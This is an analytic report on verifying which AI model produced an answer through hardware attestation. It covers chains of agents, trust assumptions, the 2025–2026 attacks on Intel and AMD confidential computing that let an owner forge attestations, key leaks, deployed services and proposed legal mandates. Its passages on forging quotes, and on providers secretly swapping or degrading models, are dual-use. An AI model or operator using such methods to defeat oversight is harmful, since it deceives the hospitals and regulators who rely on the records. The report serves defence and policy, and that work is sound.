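Suppose every branch has hardware evidence except the interaction tool. If the final record contains a hash of the tool's reply, the hospital can still show that the attested weights produced the dose after receiving that reply. It can't show what software produced the reply, so it can no longer claim that the answer came entirely from attested sources. If the reply wrongly approved 50 mg, the hospital knows which company to question. If the record left out the reply, the operator could blame the tool or the model, and the hospital couldn't tell which was responsible.

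*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), a preprint from the company Genupixel Technology, proves a version of this result for a chain of agents. Suppose agent A sends its output to agent B, which sends its own to agent C. If nobody can verify what A ran, A could have sent anything. Checking B shows only that B correctly processed what it received, and the same is true of C. One unverifiable agent therefore breaks the chain of verification for every agent after it, even if all later checks succeed. The point is simple, but designers could easily miss it if they reported only the share of agents that passed.

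If each service an agent calls has a 95% chance of providing a valid record, and the chances are independent, an answer that depends on ten services will have a complete set of records only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

Zhou suggests repairing a break by attesting the unverified agent in a TEE, running the step twice, or having a person check the result. A clinician who confirms the interaction check can make the dose safer to use and give later steps an input that somebody vouches for, but the hospital still won't know what software did the original check.

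An auditor could also rerun the unverified agent, but this works poorly if its model rarely produces similar text twice. Across nine models, Zhou found that the average share of matching characters between repeated outputs ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. For prose, the basic test accepts a match as low as 10%. Zhou describes outputs from different providers as well below that limit, but gives their average match as 11.4%, which would pass. Zhou combines several similarity measures to make the test stricter. Hardware attestation is still a better choice for an agent in the middle of a chain, because it does not depend on the model repeating its output.

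Zhou's system marks the record when verification fails and lowers the trust rating of the agents that follow. If the hospital's answer carried such a mark, the operator could still prove which weights produced the dose, but could not present the whole answer as attested.

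## Which assumptions does the chain rest on, and which have failed?

A chain of records can pass every check and still be false, because each check relies on assumptions it doesn't test. The hospital's verifier can confirm that an Intel processor's key signed a quote, but it can't confirm that the key never left the processor. The hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold are called its trusted computing base. The chain behind the disputed dose also depends on people outside that base, such as whoever guards the server.

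| Assumption about | Whom the hospital has to trust | What fails if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Intel or AMD, NVIDIA, and their factories | The chip may not isolate or measure software as promised, so its reports prove little |
| Vendor signing keys | The vendors and everyone who handles keys for them | A stolen chip key can sign false quotes, and a stolen root key can certify chips that do not exist |
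| Physical security | Whoever owns the server or can open it | Someone can tamper with the hardware and forge attestations |
| Firmware | The vendors that write it and the operator that installs updates | The host can use known flaws to get into the virtual machine |
| Measured software | The people who wrote and audited it, including millions of lines of dependencies | The program can hash the wrong file, or leak the key that a relay attack needs, while its measurement stays correct |
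| Reference values | Whoever publishes the known-good hashes | The verifier accepts a malicious program |
| Verifier | Whoever runs the check and wrote its code | False evidence passes |
| Log | The log's operator and the people who monitor it | An operator can hide a malicious release or backdate a record |
| Clock | Whoever supplies the time or the nonce | An old record passes for a new one |
| Cryptography | Nobody in particular, but the hospital assumes that no one can break the hash functions and signatures | Anyone who breaks them can swap files or forge signatures |

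Failures inside the server do the most damage because they affect several claims at once. The measured software computes the hashes of the weights and the training data, so an operator who can replace that software unnoticed can falsify the claims about the software, the weights and the data.

The verifier can fail even when every chip works. In *Identifying a Critical Attestation Bypass Vulnerability in Apache Teaclave*, Huneau and Lauverjat describe a flaw in an open-source confidential computing project that could have let an attacker sit between a user and the protected program. Huneau and Lauverjat work for Mithril Security, which sells a similar product, but the project fixed the flaw after their article appeared, which supports their finding.

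The clock is a weak point because a virtual machine often gets the date from its host, which the operator controls. Sokolov lists the three ways to show a record's age under the IETF's architecture: timestamps from synchronised clocks, nonces, and epoch identifiers, which are values that a trusted party sends to everyone at intervals. Each one requires trusting somebody else. For example, the regulator has to rely on the hospital's account of its nonce.

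### Attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026

In these two years, researchers broke assumptions about chip design, signing keys, physical security and firmware. They did so in laboratories, and several of the teams warned the vendors before publishing. Four of the attacks require physical access to the server:

- WireTap (2025), from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, can expose the attestation keys of Intel's SGX, and Intel replied that such attacks were outside the protection it offered and that it would not register a vulnerability.
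- Battering RAM (2025), from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham, works on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory and can also expose SGX's attestation keys, but both companies put it outside their threat models, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*.
- TEE.fail (2025), which Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* announced, affects Intel and AMD servers with current memory, also needs control of the operating system, and yielded keys that can make unprotected NVIDIA GPUs pass as protected; the company's answer in AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) was that it planned no mitigations.
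- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, report an attack from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham and Google that affects Intel TDX, a version of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, needs brief physical access as well as control of the server's software, and can forge attestations on TDX; Intel and AMD again called it out of scope.

The other attacks need control of the host's software, which whoever runs the server already has. Some also need control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server:

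- *RMPocalypse* (2025), from ETH Zurich, affects every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP and compromises all of its guarantees, by the researchers' account, and SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the flaw a severity score of 6.0 out of 10.
- StackWarp, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, lets someone who controls the host run code inside protected virtual machines on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, with no forged attestations mentioned in The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), and AMD released updates in July and October 2025.
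- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, report an ETH Zurich attack that can forge attestations on AMD servers if the attacker controls the host's software and BIOS, and AMD has issued patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.
- Mior, also from ETH Zurich, can forge valid attestations, as XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains, but needs control of the hypervisor and BIOS and a device such as a graphics card; the team tested one Zen 5 processor, and AMD has listed a firmware fix.
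- Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, lets a hypervisor read data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors, and the report in The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) mentions a fix from AMD but no forged attestations.

An attack that cannot forge a quote can still lead to false records. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, and StackWarp recovered a private signing key. An operator who used a similar attack to steal the session key that signs the hospital's answers could sign answers from any model, and those answers would trace back to a genuine quote.

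### What a dishonest owner can forge

DDRop matters most for the training and answer records, because PAL\*M runs on Intel TDX. Chantasantitam and colleagues require that a malicious prover be unable to generate false attestations, but they exclude physical attacks, including devices on the memory bus and swapped GPUs. PAL\*M can therefore meet the requirement only if the prover cannot open the server.

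De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own virtual machine, which could run any software they chose, and obtained a valid Intel report with the launch measurement of a legitimate machine. The researchers describe the attack, DDRop, as the first of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). They could read another customer's machine only in TDX's default memory protection mode, but they could forge their own machine's measurement in both that mode and the stronger one.

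The launch measurement is the value in the MRTD register. Malicious firmware can misreport everything that loads after it, but the launch measurement would normally reveal that firmware. If an owner can forge the measurement, the quote contains no other evidence of the fraud.

Suppose the developer that claims to have used the 50,000 approved clinical notes owns the training server. It could run a program that trains on other data, or doesn't train at all, and puts the approved hashes in the report data. Intel's genuine key would sign the report. A verifier checking the chain from the previous section would find dataset 3d52 and weights e8b7 where it expected them.

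The chip claim would still be true in this case, because a genuine Intel processor signed the quote. But an owner who extracted the processor's key could sign quotes on any computer, making that claim false too. The GPU's own attestation would not help much. According to the TEE.fail researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's GPU protection uses the CPU's confidential virtual machine as its "trust anchor", so their attack also broke GPU attestation.

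The formal proof for PAL\*M assumes that the hardware works. None of this contradicts the proof, but it does mean that the guarantee doesn't cover a dishonest owner of the machine. The expense would do little to deter such an owner, since the parts for one DDRop device cost $159 and the researchers have published their designs. But the owner would still need skilled staff who kept quiet about the fraud.

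The guarantee is much stronger if the developer rents its server, because the developer then controls the software but can't open the server without help from someone at the cloud company. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as providers with suitable GPUs.

### For whom the vendors' reply is enough

Intel and AMD say that attackers with physical access are outside their threat models (the kinds of attack they claim to protect against), and they are right about what they promised. Intel points to a paper it published in 2021, which said that this type of memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against such attackers and doesn't protect integrity. AMD cites a table in its technical paper. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same reply to an earlier physical attack.

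In the post *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, security writer Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues also point out that confidential computing is meant to protect even against the cloud provider. They list rogue technicians, people who tamper with hardware during delivery, and governments that compel access as other possible attackers. The "tamper-proof" description that RAND's guide repeated is now hard to defend.

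The wording of the promise matters less to a user than who can open the server.

| User's situation | Who can open the server | Is the vendors' reply enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's operator rents servers from an independent cloud company | The cloud company | Mostly, since the operator would need an accomplice there |
| The hospital's operator owns its servers | The operator | No |
| A developer fears that a cloud company will steal its weights | The cloud company | Only if the company would not tamper with its own hardware |
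| A regulator checks a company that trains in its own data centre | The company | No |
| An inspector checks another state's data centre | The other state | No |

The favourable answer for rented servers holds only if the hospital insists on quotes from processors that the cloud company owns. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that each SGX platform has its own key, so one leak compromises only that processor's identity. But a verifier can't tell whether a particular quote was signed with a leaked key. An operator could therefore rent servers in a well-guarded data centre, buy one more server for itself, extract that server's key and send the hospital quotes signed with it. Intel says that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold, and it advises relying parties to understand how well those machines are protected.

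France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but considers it a significant extra layer of defence that can make attacks from the host harder. This is a good reason for the hospital to prefer an operator that uses it, but a regulator who needs proof against the owner of the machine should not rely on it alone.

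### Patches and revocation

Patches work best against attacks through software. AMD says it does not trust the BIOS or the hypervisor, so Fabricked and Mior fall within its threat model, and it has responded to both with fixes. But the operator, whom the hospital may distrust, has to install them. The verifier therefore has to enforce its check for outdated firmware, and AMD's per-chip keys make this straightforward.

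Some fixes are harder to check from outside. One of the researchers who found StackWarp advised operators to turn off hyperthreading (running two tasks at once on one processor core) for virtual machines that need high integrity. An honest operator can do this in an afternoon, but the hospital benefits only if the attestation shows that the operator did it.

Patches also take time. The ETH Zurich team told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and AMD published its guidance in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. For Mior, AMD listed a fix dated 12 August 2026 but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. During such a gap, a verifier that rejects unpatched servers may have to reject all of them.

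New flaws have kept appearing in the same parts of AMD's design. Mior does not rely on Fabricked and works whether or not Fabricked has been patched. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another related attack, and the same research group has published one more, Staleus. According to XCA, the group's website, the settings involved extend across dozens of components, and nobody can test every combination or formally verify them at scale. In February, AMD (2026) also released a list of flaws that it and outside auditors had found in its server processors. It is good that AMD looks for and fixes flaws, but on this record the hospital should expect more of them.

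When a vendor learns that someone has extracted a processor's key, it can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers will then reject new quotes signed with that key. This works only if the vendor finds out, and an owner who extracted the key from its own server would have a strong reason to hide the extraction.

Old machines make the problem worse. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* extracted attestation keys from an outdated SGX computer that a video player still accepted, and used them to obtain the secrets that protect Blu-ray discs. Earlier, *SGAxe* retrieved an SGX attestation key and passed off fake enclaves as genuine. A service that accepts old hardware to avoid losing customers is exposed to all of that hardware's known flaws, no matter how good the latest patches are.

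### Better memory, guarded sites and seals

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* notes that a simple software patch cannot fix DDRop because the weakness is in the hardware. The processor can decrypt what it reads from memory, but it cannot tell whether this is the latest value written there. Security engineers call the missing guarantee freshness.

A processor could provide freshness with a tree of hashes like the Merkle tree described earlier. It would keep the top hash inside the chip, where nobody can alter it, and check each value it reads against the tree. This adds work to every read and write. The virtual machine in the PAL\*M tests had 128 GB of memory, or about two billion 64-byte blocks. If each hash covers eight below it, the tree needs 11 levels, and the processor might have to check several of them for a single read. Intel's original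 SGX did provide freshness, but for a much smaller protected memory. Intel and AMD gave up these checks so that they could protect larger memories, according to a statement by the Battering RAM researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

Freshness alone would not stop TEE.fail, which exposed secrets without changing what was in memory. Chip makers would also need to change their encryption. The Hacker News (2025) reports the study's finding that Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. Intel recommends its stronger memory mode as protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but that mode is only a partial substitute for these changes, since DDRop could forge a measurement in it too. Even if the vendors redesigned their chips, operators would have to buy new servers to benefit.

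Until then, the building has to provide the physical protection. Locked cages, guards and cameras make it harder for a technician or visitor to reach a server, but they don't stop the company that employs the guards. If the dispute is with the owner, someone independent has to control access. A regulator could require an outside firm to hold the keys to the racks, and states that have an agreement could post inspectors at each other's sites. Both arrangements cost far more than checking a signature.

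Seals and tamper sensors are cheaper because inspectors don't have to be there all the time. They can reveal tampering at the next visit but can't prevent it. If an inspector finds a seal intact on 1 March and broken on 1 June, every record the server made between those dates becomes doubtful, including the accurate ones. More frequent visits shorten that period. The seals also have to go on before anyone can tamper with the server, and De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could install a device while the server is in transit. Inspectors can't count on a drop in speed to reveal such a device. Earlier devices for current memory slowed the server, but DDRop's runs at full speed and takes only minutes to install.

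### When links fail together

Suppose the chain has ten links and each one holds with a probability of 99%. These figures are only for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the links fail independently, the chance that all ten hold is:

0.99^10 ≈ 0.904

If the hospital can't assume that the links fail independently, it can be sure only of a lower figure, 0.90. Each of the ten links fails 1% of the time, and in the worst case no two fail at once, so there is a failed link 10 × 1% = 10% of the time. Links can also fail together, for example because they all depend on the same processor design.

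| How the ten links fail | Chance that all ten hold | Chance that all ten fail at once |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.904 | 1 in 10^20 |
| Never at the same time | 0.90 | 0 |
| Always together, through one shared root | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

A shared root gives the highest chance that the whole chain holds, but if the root fails, the hospital can't prove any of the links. With independent links, about 96% of failures involve just one link. If only the base model's training record turned out to be false, for example, the hospital could still show which weights produced the dose and how the developer had fine-tuned them.

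A chain built with PAL\*M comes closer to having a shared root, because all four records in the worked example would rely on Intel TDX and NVIDIA's GPUs, even if different companies produced the records. A flaw in TDX could undermine all four at once.

The arithmetic also describes accidents better than attacks. A cheating operator looks for the weakest link, so nine strong links don't compensate for one the operator knows how to break. Once someone publishes a method for breaking a link, the chance of failure on a vulnerable server depends mostly on whether the owner wants to use that method.

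Using hardware from several vendors makes the links more independent. Suppose an operator answers the hospital's question on an AMD server and checks the answer on an Intel server with the same weights. If each kind of evidence fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail only 0.01% of the time. Two AMD servers with the same flaw would fail together, so the figure would stay at 1%. The 2026 attacks give some support to this approach, since XCA says Staleus does not apply to Intel TDX or Arm's equivalent.

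However, the vendors share some weaknesses. TEE.fail and DDRop both affect Intel and AMD, although DDRop's effect on AMD is more limited. An owner who can open one server can also open the other. Both servers would probably use NVIDIA GPUs. All three companies are American, so their independence from one another would do less to reassure a state that fears the US government. SC Media reports that researchers and regulators, including Germany's cybersecurity agency, question whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty while users must still trust the manufacturer.

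Combining different kinds of evidence gives more independence than combining different brands of chip. If an auditor reruns the disputed answer on its own machine and the result agrees with the attested record, an operator who cheated must have defeated two methods that share almost no assumptions. This works for the weights claim, but the data claim has no comparable second method yet, so a hardware failure weakens it more.

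### Old records after a key leaks

The hospital may need its record years after the answer, and by then someone may have extracted the key that signed it. Suppose the server answers in March 2026, its key leaks in 2028, and a regulator takes up the dispute in 2029. Anyone with the leaked key can sign a quote dated March 2026 that contains any hashes they choose. Both the forged and genuine signatures will verify, so the regulator can't tell the two quotes apart by examining them.

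The hospital can prevent this by putting the hash of the quote in a transparency log when it receives the answer. The log entry shows that the quote existed in March 2026, two years before the leak, so nobody could have made it with the leaked key. The hospital doesn't have to log the question or the answer, so it reveals nothing about the patient. A forger in 2028 can add a new entry but can't insert one among the 2026 entries if other organisations have kept copies of the log's earlier state. Otherwise, the regulator would have to trust the log's operator about the date.

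A log entry made after the leak has no such value. Genuine records that nobody logged before the leak become as doubtful as forgeries. A dishonest operator could also disown a genuine quote that embarrassed it by claiming that the hospital, or someone else with the leaked key, had forged it.

Vendors' revocation lists can make a key leak worse for honest users, because a verifier that rejects all revoked keys will also reject quotes signed before the leak. In Sokolov's scheme, evidence counts as "Expired" if its signing key has lapsed, even if it once matched the reference values. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to trust a running server, but for an archive, the verifier needs a rule that accepts a quote if the log shows it is older than the leak. The hospital should also save the certificates, revocation lists and reference values from the day of the answer, since the companies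 that publish them may not keep them available.

Alternatively, an independent verifier could check the quote on the day and sign the result. The regulator could then rely on the verifier's signature instead of the processor's. But the verifier's signature also depends on a key, so the hospital should log the result too. Logging also offers some protection if someone eventually breaks the signature scheme itself, as long as the log's hash function remains secure.

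The hard part is knowing when a key leaked. The vendor may not learn until 2028 that a thief extracted the key in 2025. If the thief is the server's owner, the quote from March 2026 may have been false from the start, and the log will prove only that the owner made it on that date. Flaws in the chips raise the same problem. A quote that an AMD server signed in January 2026 predates the publication of Fabricked in April, but the researchers had reported the flaw in August 2025, and nobody can rule out that someone else had found it before them.

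## How much of the chain exists in working services and in law?

A hospital that sends its question to one of the main commercial models receives no hardware evidence with the answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the May 2026 documentation for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, and found that none offered attestation through its API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach the models. Some other services do provide attested evidence, but their developers mostly wanted to keep questions private and rarely aimed to show which model answered.

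| Claim | What the main APIs offered in May 2026 | What other services offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nothing | A customer who rents a confidential server can check its attestation, and Apple's devices have checked Apple's servers since 2024 |
| Location | The region that accepted the request, by the provider's account | The same, unless someone runs a timing test or an inspection |
| Software | Nothing | Apple has published its server software since 2024, and Google has published hashes since November 2025 |
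| Weights | The model's name, by the provider's account | An Azure service had a public policy listing approved model versions by April 2026 |
| Data | The developer's own documentation | The same |
| Answer | Signatures on some reasoning text, which only the provider checks | An encrypted connection to an attested server |

Even the location entry is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's own API let customers choose only between the United States and "global", so the hospital could not have asked it for Frankfurt. (Cloud companies that resell the models offer narrower regions.)

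### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the model on a user's device. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly listed software can read it. Apple enters the measurement of every release in a transparency log and promises to publish the software within 90 days. A device may therefore trust a release for up to 90 days before outsiders can inspect it, but Apple cannot later hide what it ran.

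Apple gives its model files the same protection against tampering as its code. The user's device checks the server before deciding whether to send a question. This gives the user good reason to believe the answer came from listed software, but Apple does not describe any signed receipt, naming the weights and the answer, that the user could show a regulator.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested how much outsiders can verify about the service. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and nobody can rebuild the released programs from it and compare hashes. In the published code, a server checks the signature on a token that shows a device may use the service, but the live service accepted tokens with the signature blanked out. An auditor who had read only the code would have missed this. The flaw did little practical harm, because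 an attacker would still have needed a second, valid token.

Apple does not let the public send its model arbitrary questions, so Dittmar and colleagues had to build their own means of querying it to test it. The model scored somewhat below Apple's published result on MMLU. They also found that the same model was answering from December 2025 to early March 2026, although a new one was announced in January.

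Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so users depend on one company for every claim, though there are some outside checks. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and an independent observer monitors the inspection when the server reaches the data centre. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes a report by Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's claims about its controls over preparing the servers.

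In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so someone who could forge an Intel quote would still have to defeat at least one other root. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware in the fleet, which should make it harder to pass off quotes from a server bought elsewhere. These are sensible defences against attacks like DDRop, but Apple was phasing them in over the summer, and in July InfoQ (2026) still described the rollout as a preview.

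Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The company publishes hashes of its server programs but not the programs themselves, so an outsider could tell that a program had changed but not what the change did. The servers check one another against reference values that Google keeps internally. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

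For now, users have to rely on the auditors Google hired. NCC Group (2025) spent 21 person-days on the system's architecture, 20 on its encryption and attestation, and 44 on other components, including the ledger and the relay that hides users' internet addresses. The review was serious, but it covers the system as it was in 2025. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for the same purpose, calls Google's assurances difficult to verify.

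Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, combines TEEs, attestation and a transparency log, according to a sysdesign-wiki summary of Meta's April 2025 engineering post. It is meant to run AI on users' messages while preserving the privacy of end-to-end encryption. The relay vulnerability that Sardar's group reported would undermine both that privacy and any attempt to trace an answer to the hardware that produced it.

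All three services are designed to delete each request and hide who sent it, but the hospital needs a record that lasts for years. Both goals can be met if the server sends the hospital a signed answer record and then deletes all its own data from the request.

Apple has already designed something similar for photographs. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes Apple Reference Image, in which an iPhone's camera sensor signs the raw picture with a key that, according to Apple, never leaves the sensor. The phone's security processor adds its own signature. Private Cloud Compute then checks both signatures, develops the picture into an ordinary image file and obtains a final signature for it. Anyone who disputes the photograph can trace it back to the hardware. Apple built this chain because it wanted proof of origin, which suggests that AI answers lack a similar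 record mostly because providing one has not been a priority.

### Companies that sell attested inference

Smaller companies sell access to open models on attested hardware. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar audited one of these services, Venice, for which he also writes software. The user's computer encrypts the question to a key in an Intel TDX quote. A gateway decrypts the question inside a TEE, checks the next machine's attestation and forwards the question towards a GPU. Bednar could verify the chain as far as that second machine.

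Bednar also found several gaps. The gateway assembles its code at start-up from a stored cache, so the quote does not establish exactly what code ran. If its check of the next machine fails, the gateway records the failure but can still pass the question on. The measurements cover neither the serving software nor the weights, so a hospital using this service would have evidence about privacy but almost none about which model answered. Bednar mentions a dashboard run by Andrew Miller that tests about twenty such providers every day. Those tests also showed that Venice's attestation covers only parts of the system.

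Existing hardware is enough to close the gap in the weights claim. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a research system that builds the expected hashes of the model's files into the attested software. At start-up, a loader compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with those hashes, and the serving program loads the model only if they match. Anyone who checks the software's measurement also knows which weights it will accept.

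Microsoft appears to come closer to this than most companies. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an Azure service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the operator's instructions to the model. That would support the weights claim for the service as a whole, but the hospital would still need a record of its own answer. Ansari left Azure's OpenAI service out of the review because it largely repeats OpenAI's own, so "the main APIs offer nothing" may slightly understate what Microsoft offers.

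A hospital that wants the strongest evidence today can rent a confidential server, run an open model on it and do the checks itself. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, which issues website certificates, now offers independent attestation on Google's cloud, so a hospital there doesn't have to rely on the cloud company's verifier. But the hospital has to maintain the service, and it can't use the closed models from the largest developers.

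### How close the main providers are

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use. Ansari calls attested inference "near-term", meaning two to three years away, because the hardware is in production and providers only have to decide to offer it. A certificate that binds each answer to the question, the weights and the hardware "requires R&D", meaning it is roughly five to ten years away.

The first rating is convincing, but the second looks too pessimistic for models that fit on one server. PAL\*M produced such a record for Llama-3.1-8B, and the guardrail system of Jin and colleagues attested each response in about a tenth of a second. The remaining work for these models is ordinary engineering. Five to ten years is more plausible for services that spread one answer over many machines. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, but a second person re-rated seven of the 20, agreeing on five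 and differing by one step on the other two.

Ansari classes 15 of the 20 mechanisms as already deployable, but a mechanism counts if a major provider sells the technology behind it, even if outsiders cannot verify the result. Reports of model evaluations qualify, although none of the providers signs its results. The signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to parts of a model's reasoning also qualify. The company can use these to recognise the text when a customer sends it back through its API, but the hospital could not use them to tell which weights produced it. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the servers itself.

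Anthropic has been working on the problem since at least June 2025, when its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) said that the company was researching and building technology to give users cryptographic guarantees about their data. The report published with it, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), covers design principles and security risks. The purposes given by Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, are securing model weights and keeping users' data private, and do not include letting customers know which weights produced their answers.

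Eleven months later, Ansari found no mention of confidential inference in Anthropic's or OpenAI's documentation, which suggests that nothing had reached customers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, puts the chance that both companies will launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%. Even if they do, a privacy service like Apple's would not give the hospital its receipt.

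### Signed models and training records

If a developer signs the weights it publishes, a verifier gets a reference value it can trace to that developer. The tools for this exist. In NVIDIA's design for confidential servers, for example, each server fetches signed and encrypted model files directly into protected memory. But the study of Hugging Face that Cesarano and Monperrus cite found that models there rarely had signed information about their origins. Signing a file takes little effort, so developers probably don't do it because few customers check signatures and they see no benefit.

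Signed training records are further from use in working services. PAL\*M and Atlas are research prototypes, and none of the providers in Ansari's review attested even an evaluation, which takes far less time than a training run. A customer who wants to know what data went into a commercial model has to rely on what its developer chose to publish.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which can include medical software, to log events automatically. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months and maintain technical documentation that covers the training data. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, including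 publishing a summary of their training content.

The Act lets an operator meet the logging duty with records from its own software, without a hardware signature, so the hospital could receive a lawful log that lists the wrong model. Six months of retention is also short for a medical dispute. The Act separately requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable way, but the mark only has to show that the output came from AI.

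Rules based on computing power do not help trace individual answers either. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it places extra obligations on the developer. Ansari points out that this threshold applies only to training and creates no duty about inference. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations with the same limitation.

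California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It does not require independent audits or hardware attestation. Requiring audits would help only partly, because an auditor who visits once a year sees the records and systems that the company presents that week. The closest thing to a hardware mandate is the Chip Security Act, a bill that covers where exported chips are but not what they computed.

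### Should the law demand attestation?

The case for a mandate is that nobody can check a provider's self-report. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists what a provider could do without customers noticing, besides swapping or compressing the model: skip some of the model's layers, cut the text it reads, reduce the time it spends reasoning, or return a stored answer to a similar question. A regulator with the operator's logs can check little more than the customer can. The absence of receipts also shows that providers are slow to offer them voluntarily.

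Well-tuned confidential GPUs lose only a few percent of their speed on inference, so the slowdown is a weak objection there. But somebody also has to audit each release and publish its reference values, which would be a greater burden for a small operator that updates its software every week than it is for Apple.

Dependence on a few vendors is a stronger objection. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Jang reports learning at an October 2025 industry workshop that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Google says its TPU platform is comparable to a typical TEE, but Google both makes the chips and judges their attestations. A law requiring conventional confidential GPUs would push developers towards NVIDIA, while accepting any company's own scheme would let Google vouch for itself. Requiring two independent roots of trust, as Apple does for some components, would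 be a reasonable compromise.

A law could also accept mathematical proofs, which need no trusted chip. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* puts the slowdown from these proofs at several orders of magnitude. Sable has made that figure out of date for some open models, but proving every answer would still take far too much computation.

A hash reveals nothing useful about a model's weights, which weakens the objection developers may raise that records would expose trade secrets. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes using a confidential GPU to certify a closed model's test scores, much as Schnabl and colleagues proposed. The serving software is open source, so customers can read the code that hashes the loaded weights. Developers have a stronger case against disclosing training records, which could expose them to liability.

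The most serious objection is that attestation can give false assurance. Husain and Nguyen built a simulation of Apple's photo service with two versions of the server program, and entered both in the list of approved software. Both versions passed the same checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs. But one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data from each photograph, enough to rebuild a 64-by-64-pixel copy almost perfectly. The attestation correctly identified an approved program, but nobody had established what that program did. The simulation used no Apple hardware and is not evidence that Apple secretly keeps such data.

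A hospital could be misled in the same way if a law required only a valid attestation quote from listed software. An operator could list a program that hashes the audited weights but uses different weights to answer. The records would look more trustworthy than an ordinary log but be just as wrong. To prevent this, the law would also have to require reference values from an independent auditor.

The available technology points towards a narrow mandate. For uses where one wrong answer can injure someone, a law could require operators to supply a signed record of the weights and the answer whenever the model runs on a single server, because researchers have already shown how to do it. Requiring the same for large training runs would be premature while no tested system covers thousands of GPUs. The law would not cover models that people run on their own computers. An operator that owns its servers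 could still forge the hardware evidence, so regulators would also need inspections.
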